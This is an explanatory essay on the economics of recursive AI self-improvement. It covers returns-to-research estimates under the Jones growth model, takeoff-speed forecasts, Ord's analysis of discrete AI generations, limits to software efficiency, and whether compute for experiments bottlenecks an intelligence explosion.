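### Which premises need measurement?

Some steps in these arguments follow from definitions, and no experiment could overturn them. Others are claims about how AI research works.

| Premise | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Designing AI is a cognitive task | By definition |
| A better designer than any human can improve on the best human design, if improvement is possible | By reasoning from the definition |
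| Enough gains of a fixed percentage add up to superintelligence | By arithmetic, once people agree on a scale |
| Developers can extend the method that produces AGI | By trying, as they already have in mathematics |
| Each improvement makes the next at least as achievable | By measuring the returns to AI research |
| Skill at AI research leads to other abilities | By testing systems across many fields |
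| Millions of copies can do useful research together | By experiments with large groups of AI agents |
| Nobody stops the process | By waiting, since it depends on choices people have not made |

Good left out the premise about returns, and philosophers have not been able to settle it in the sixty years since. Chan and colleagues explain that estimating these returns well requires data on how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Much of that data exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it.

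## When does AI research by AI keep accelerating?

Fully automated AI research would keep accelerating if each improvement enlarged the AI workforce enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Economists compare these two effects using the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Most published estimates for AI are a little above 1, but their error ranges usually extend below it.

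### The Jones model

The equation behind r comes from the study of economic growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a country with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model that fits the record better. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

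A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, some researchers work on the same idea without knowing it, and all of them spend time coordinating, so economists usually expect λ to be below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

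The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times better, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to keep rising fast enough for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. This happens when technology grows r = λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. If r is 0.5, for example, a workforce that grows by 4% a year can sustain 2% annual growth in technology. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, which supplies the extra researchers.

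Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues tested the idea on real industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found the eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad used against Bostrom, and the same pattern in other industries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite two reviews that pooled many such studies. One found that a larger stock of existing ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find. The other found a fairly strong penalty for having more researchers work at the same time.

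### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all of AI research as well as people can. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, and the workforce depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. If C is the computing power a company devotes to them, then:

L = C × A

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

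dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent of A, which is 1 + λ − β. If the exponent is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the percentage rises as the software improves. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent, unlike most of the literature. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 in Ord's paper but 1.5 in most others. Under both definitions, research accelerates when r is above 1, but an r of 1.2 describes a much stronger feedback loop in Ord's paper than it does elsewhere.

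Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the exponent into two feedback loops. The 1 − β part is the effect of existing technology on further progress when the workforce stays the same. Studies of software put it below 1, so progress by a fixed group of human researchers slows. The λ part exists only because better AI adds researchers. The substitution assumes people are no longer needed, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's partly automated loop is too weak to sustain itself.

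### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that computing power is fixed, λ is 0.6, and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The starting continuous growth rate of efficiency, g₀, is then ln 3, or about 1.10 per year.

From the equation above, the growth rate g is proportional to A^(λ−β). So when efficiency rises by 1%, the growth rate changes by about (λ−β)%. Since efficiency itself rises at the rate g, the growth rate changes at the speed (λ−β) × g². Solving this gives the growth rate after t years:

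g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 − (λ−β) × g₀ × t)

If λ is greater than β, the denominator shrinks to zero and the growth rate becomes infinite. When r is 1.5, β is 0.4, and this happens after 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 4.5 years.

| r | β | Growth rate after 2 years (start = 1) | Growth rate after 4 years | Total efficiency gain after 4 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 8.3 | About 38,000-fold | Diverges after about 4.5 years |
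| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.8 | About 330-fold | Diverges after about 9 years |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 81-fold | Keeps tripling every year |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | About 29-fold | Keeps slowing down |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinite values literally, since something would interrupt the process first, such as a physical limit or the minimum time that each cycle of the loop takes. The equation is still useful if it describes a long stretch of progress before that point, just as exponential growth describes a bacterial population until the food runs out.

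Progress that "fizzles" can still be fast. With r at 0.8, the growth rate falls to about 55% of its starting value in five years, but by then efficiency has risen more than fiftyfold. It would also be hard to tell early on whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. After one year, the growth rate would be about 12% above its starting value if r were 1.2 and about 14% below if r were 0.8. Current measurements of efficiency are much too rough to detect that difference.

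### Estimates for AI

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four measurements of efficiency progress and gets a continuous growth rate of 0.92 per year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Research effort, measured by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, has grown at 0.86 per year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has brought slightly more than a doubling of efficiency.

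Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a similar ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and estimated it at 1 to 4. In the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from progress in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and fitted the Jones model to three branches of AI. Erdil and colleagues had earlier fitted the model to Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have improved it steadily since 2013. The table shows Tadepalli's comparison of the estimates.

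| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, four measurements pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

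Ho and Whitfill's third field was reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues give its 90% interval as 0.38 to 2.71 and put the central estimates for all three fields between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

That result depends on counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 per year and its spending on computing power at about 1.3, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.3. But researchers also had far more computing power, which Ho and Whitfill give about two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. The weighted average growth in research effort is about 1.15, which lowers r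 to about 0.96. Whether r is above the threshold at OpenAI therefore depends on whether computing power is counted, and the estimate from papers is about twice as high as the one that includes both staff and computing power.

### Why historical data cannot pin r down

Estimating r is hard partly because nobody knows which research to count. Language models use "residual connections", which pass information past some of the layers in a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would leave out that work, but counting all vision papers would include a great deal that never helped language models. The choice has a large effect on the estimate. If research effort across the whole field grew half as fast as at the leading companies, using the broader measure would double the estimate. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would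 probably raise their figures.

Economists have the same difficulty in older fields. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors on the falling price of light, which would have made an excellent case study. Bloom's team dropped it because they could not work out how to add up the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The data often cannot show which measure is right. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test, that a model including research effort should fit the record better than one in which λ is zero and research effort has no effect. Often no available measure passes this test. Research obviously affects progress, so the failure means that the records are too short and noisy to show by how much.

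Measurements of efficiency are even less consistent. Two of the figures that Tadepalli pools come from teams led by Hans Gundlach. One team tracked the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. The other retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help larger models much more. Without those changes, the gain was about 2.6-fold over the eleven years. Dividing each growth rate by the same growth in staff would give an r of about 1.4 for the first team's rate and about 0.1 for the second's without those changes.

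The low figure probably understates what researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips, since a laboratory that could not train larger models would look for other kinds of improvement. But it points to a bias that Chan and colleagues also describe. Efficiency and computing power grew together for years, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more computing power, which would not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

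r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on reasoning or better software for using tools. These improvements account for much of the recent progress in AI, so the omission could be serious.

Even a perfect measurement of r would not determine how fast an explosion would be. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, but the formula in the worked example depends on their difference. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from efficiency that doubles every four and a half months, they calculate that fully automated research would progress ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

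A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. This is the opposite of the duplicated effort that λ normally represents, and it conflicts with the penalty that studies of other fields have found. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, research would still accelerate, but the tenfold acceleration would take about three years, which would change the date a good deal.

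The Jones model may also fail at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could improve software by any amount almost immediately. They object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation that limits parallel work, but it is harder to estimate than the original.

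Finally, r can change over time. It must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. It may already be falling, since researchers have used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of old data will not help much and that researchers should run controlled experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover.

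### Cheaper AI researchers or smarter ones?

The equation L = C × A allows AI researchers to become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore says that the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and leaves a real gap in modelling an intelligence explosion. The difference matters because adding researchers cannot always make up for limited ability. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

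Economists model efficiency because they can measure it without agreeing on a unit of intelligence. Ord regards the result as close to a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought faster progress than making them more efficient. His view is reasonable as long as AI can already do every part of the research. If it can't, adding copies may achieve much less than the model predicts.

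The equation can also account for intelligence if the effective workforce grows in proportion to A^c instead of A. The exponent c is 1 when better software only provides more copies, and could be higher if it also provides more capable researchers. The exponent of A becomes 1 + cλ − β, and research accelerates when c × r is above 1. Research would then accelerate with an r of 0.8 if c were above 1.25, but would not accelerate with an r of 1.5 if c were below about 0.67.

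Nobody has measured c. One brilliant researcher may find things that no number of mediocre ones would, which suggests a high value. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which suggests a low one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency even when the gains take the form of more capable systems, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

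The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and instead divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. He distinguishes progress in capability, the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. He holds the human staff and the supply of chips fixed.

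In this model, research keeps accelerating only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but the same group of people still has to do the rest, which limits the pace of the whole project. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across all of them. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. Full automation is not required, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

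The estimate of efficiency returns is the 1.07 in the table above. To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for how much the remaining human tasks slow down the others, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

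He then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible range for each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

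The estimate for capability looks less secure than its high central value suggests. It assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. But current models fail at some short tasks while completing longer ones, as the coffee mugs show, and some of the hardest decisions in research are short. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take an experienced scientist a minute. If AI remained poor at such choices, research would need people for longer than the time horizons imply.

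The model also brings back part of the problem it was meant to solve. Tadepalli counts AI's improvement at a task it can already do as a gain in efficiency, so within each task a large amount of ordinary work can still replace a small amount of excellent work. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions better than any human scientist. I. J. Good had something close to such an explosion in mind, and no published estimate of r measures it.

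Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's combinations. Knowing its true rate of growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The model produced an explosion in none of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

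## How quickly could AGI lead to superintelligence?

In the best-known forecasts, superintelligence could arrive within months of AI research being automated, or it could take many decades. The length of this period, called takeoff, depends on how steep the acceleration gets and how far it goes before levelling off, neither of which depends on when it starts. AI research could speed up next year and stall after a tenfold gain in efficiency, or it could stay slow until 2045 and then produce a superintelligence in a month.

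Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster and the speedup never grows, but society still gets a decade's worth of AI progress every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the larger claim that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would require faster work in laboratories and factories as well as in software, because the claim covers technology in general.

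### Three routes round the loop

AI can speed up its own development in three ways. It can improve software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that run on existing chips. It can design better chips for existing factories to make. It can also improve chip production, with more factories and better machines. All three eventually provide more or better AI researchers, who can then repeat the process, but the time each cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time, differs enormously between them.

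The shortest feedback loops take seconds, as when an agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A better method for the main training run takes months to have an effect, because the company has to train the next model with it. A new chip design usually takes years to reach data centres in large numbers, and a new factory takes years to build. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is finding a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

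An explosion would therefore most likely start with software. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) models only this route because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip must first be manufactured at scale. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that a software explosion would be harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

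The very short loops probably can't do much alone. Ord expects that if an agent keeps redesigning its scaffold while its underlying model stays the same, it will quickly run out of improvements. The most important software loop is probably the one that includes training a new model, which takes months. The hardware loops could still matter if software progress stalled, since more chips would let AI researchers run more experiments and train larger models.

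### Can growth become infinite?

In the worked example for the Jones model, growth became infinite after about four and a half years when r was 1.5. Ord (August 2026) shows that this result depends on treating the feedback loop as continuous. In the equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a new model contributes little until its training is finished, so progress comes in steps.

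Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well. But a generation of AI may last months or years, so a continuous equation may describe AI progress less well.

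Growth in discrete steps gives a very different result from continuous growth. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. If each generation takes one year, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but capability is finite on every date. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², capability reaches infinity after exactly one year.

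No rule for the gains can produce infinity in a finite time if every generation takes a year, because only finitely many generations fit in, and each adds a finite amount. The generations themselves have to get shorter. Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Growth reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

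- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … eventually exceeds every limit.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, no matter how large the gains are. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays bounded, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date and take capability past every level.

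Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. Its generation times have a finite sum:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The gains are also unlimited, since speed doubles with each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to grow exponentially for the intervals between generations to add up to a finite time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the intervals are 2 years, ½, 2/9 and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the intervals are 2 years, 1, ⅔ and so on, and their sum grows without limit, but so slowly that more than 12,000 generations would fit into the first 20 years.

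Growth with an asymptote, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, can be slower before that point than growth without one. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds 1/n to capability. If the first generation takes a year, capability reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but a system that starts at 1 has only just passed 400 after 99 years. A system that doubled every year would never reach an asymptote, but after 99 years it would have improved by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹.

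Continuous equations can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. The time needed to climb from one level of capability, A, to the next is the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if these times have a finite sum. The sum is finite if the speed is proportional to A², but infinite if it is proportional to A × log A, which makes growth doubly exponential. This second case could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose slowly with that number, in proportion to its logarithm.

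In continuous models, growth rarely outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. It is the normal result when AI improves in discrete generations, provided that the gain per generation rises more than proportionally with capability and each generation takes at least some minimum time. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that capability is approaching infinity at a finite date. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would outgrow every exponential but never become infinite.

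### What a minimum generation time would do

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anybody can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, and each one is so much faster at research that the next takes half as long:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Suppose the first generation of AI after AGI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no lower limit on development time, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If training and testing a new model always takes at least three months, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so only four fit. If each one doubles capability, the system is 16 times as capable after two years, and it becomes another 16 times as capable in every year that follows.

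Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would accelerate and then settle into ordinary exponential growth, though at an extraordinarily fast rate, and divides this path into phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress at today's pace. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress continues exponentially at machine speed. Finally, it slows as the system approaches some upper limit.

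The acceleration would look much the same early on whether or not generations had a minimum length. In the example, the two paths are identical for the first 21 months. Forecasters may therefore learn more about the later stages from how short a generation can get, including its training run, than from the growth rate. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks whose results a program can check.

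### Forecasts of a fast takeoff

*Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario about superintelligence published in April 2025. It begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has one in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing afterwards. They estimate how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shorten that time to account for how much AI would speed up the work.

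| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

Research that would take humans 19 years would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the speed-up rises gradually from 25 to 250 times and get a median of about four months. The whole takeoff lasts about a year in their median case, but their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

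The nineteen years come from a rule about diminishing returns. The superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median one, measured in doublings of skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher, and fifteen when it matches the best. That step multiplies the total by 1.5, so a step twice as large multiplies it by 1.5 twice:

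15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the first step took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years. Nobody knows how long the first step would take, and the 80% interval for the second runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

The estimated speed-ups are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 25× by first imagining a company whose researchers work 30 times faster with the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of work. They estimate from informal polls that this shortage of computing power would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiply that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduce the result to about 26 because copies of one AI would share blind spots. The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight people, mostly friends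 of theirs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried estimating each source of speed-up separately and multiplying the estimates, which gave 417×. They rejected this figure because it felt too high, although they had used the same approach to get 5× for the superhuman coder. They say openly that their forecast relies substantially on intuition. Three professional forecasters they consulted expected the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher to take a year instead of four months.

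In December 2025, the same team at the AI Futures Project published a slower forecast, the *AI Futures Model*. It accounts for growth in computing power and puts most weight on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecast starts from an automated coder that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Lifland estimates a 30% chance of getting from there to superintelligence in less than a year and a 60% chance in less than three. The simulations alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised these figures partly because the simulations leave out AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy.

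The two forecasts differ most in how quickly AI improves at research taste. In the earlier one, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if nothing but research taste improved. Over ten doublings the difference is large:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
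|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 3.2 |
| 1.2 times | 26 |

The later estimate has at least some historical basis, because the team looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. But the range is still wide. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the earlier forecast.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with AI that can do all of AI research, hold computing power fixed, and estimate future gains mainly from past growth in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who described the work before it was published, report that Davidson saw a 50% chance of fitting three years of normal AI progress into one. That corresponds to a gain in effective compute of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times. Whether this would be enough for superintelligence depends on how far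 superintelligence is above AGI.

### The case for a slow takeoff

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a software explosion to be much smaller. They think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Even if r started above 1, it would soon fall below 1, and software efficiency would grow less than tenfold before the feedback loop stopped accelerating progress. A tenfold gain is about two years of progress at the recent rate of threefold a year.

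They also think AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity by the usual estimates, and most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment. They add that AI research needs such a wide range of abilities that companies may automate it after most other jobs. On this view, the world would change through many years of building chips, power stations and factories.

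Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research first, plenty of data to do it with, and models that are already good at coding. Their reply on timing looks strong, since AI is far better at mathematics and programming than at many ordinary jobs. The productivity figures are weak evidence for either side, because they describe economies in which people do the research. The dispute about r is harder to resolve, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's value of 4 is well above most published estimates and comes from their guesses about the human-only times.

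The two sides were closer in November 2026 than these arguments suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. These figures depend on both when takeoff starts and how fast it is, so someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2035 would give a lower number than someone who thinks a slow one is already well under way.

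### How far could it go?

Ord lists several reasons why an intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the greatest possible intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information about some fields, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. And the first AI to improve itself might have limitations that its successors never overcome.

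Physics sets some limits. Landauer's principle, from 1961, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip uses roughly 200 million times that for each arithmetic operation. The true gap is smaller, because one operation involves many bits, but chips still have a lot of room to improve. Total energy is also limited. Ord points out that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that reaching the others would be slow.

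How far a software explosion could go depends largely on the limits of software efficiency, and estimates of those limits differ by many orders of magnitude. GATE, an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency. An earlier model by Davidson has a default limit of a trillion times. If efficiency kept tripling every year, software would reach the first limit in about eight years and the second in about 25.

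Davidson and Houlden estimated the ceiling for their 2025 model by interviewing people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a discussion of the work, one of the two researchers called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulated range. A wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

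One estimate of the limit uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between a language model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Applied to the brain, these laws suggest that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman of Forethought doubts this estimate. Caution seems right, because researchers found the laws by training ordinary language models, and they may not hold for a learner so unlike anything people have built.

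The best researchers at AI companies seem to be several times better than their median colleagues at choosing experiments, with no sign that ability levels off at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that the best living scientist is unlikely to be at the maximum possible ability, but they acknowledge having little idea where that maximum is. In their scenario, AI makes research a million times faster by 2035, though they think the story would be much the same if the speed-up stopped at a thousand times.

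Even if a measure of AI performance went to infinity, the AI's intelligence might not be unlimited. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the system's accuracy has only reached 100%. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would do the kinds of task in those tests perfectly, at any length, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

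## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

Even with r above 1, the feedback loop could slow down if AI research needs something that more AI labour can't supply, such as computing power for experiments, human work on certain tasks, new data, or time to train the next model. The loop could also run fast but mainly improve AI's ability to do AI research, which would fall short of superintelligence. Researchers have proposed a way round each obstacle, but there is little data on how well these solutions would work, and the first attempt to measure the effect of computing power produced two opposite results.

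### Computing power for experiments

A company needs chips to run its AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed. If better software lets the company run a hundred times as many AI researchers, each gets about a hundredth as much hardware for experiments as before.

How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, for example by designing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. They are complements if every idea has to go through a large experiment in the end, however clever its author. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When labour (L) and computing power (K) matter equally at the start, a standard formula is:

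research effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much research effort grows if labour grows but computing power doesn't. The rows for 1 and 0 use the formula's limits at those values.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | About 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
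| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power as long as r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With two-thirds of the spending going to computing power, roughly the share at OpenAI, r would have to be above 3. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if it would also do so with a fixed number of human researchers because each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

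They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the more easily a company can substitute computing power for researchers, the more computing power per employee it should buy in response. In their model, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing power raises computing power per employee by σ%. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

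The second version of the estimate changes one assumption, because researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, which have grown enormously. It replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

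The answers differ because the price of each operation fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the newest models need a thousand times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times more. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power over these years. In the first version, they were spending more on something that had become cheaper, which is how buyers treat a substitute. In the second, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

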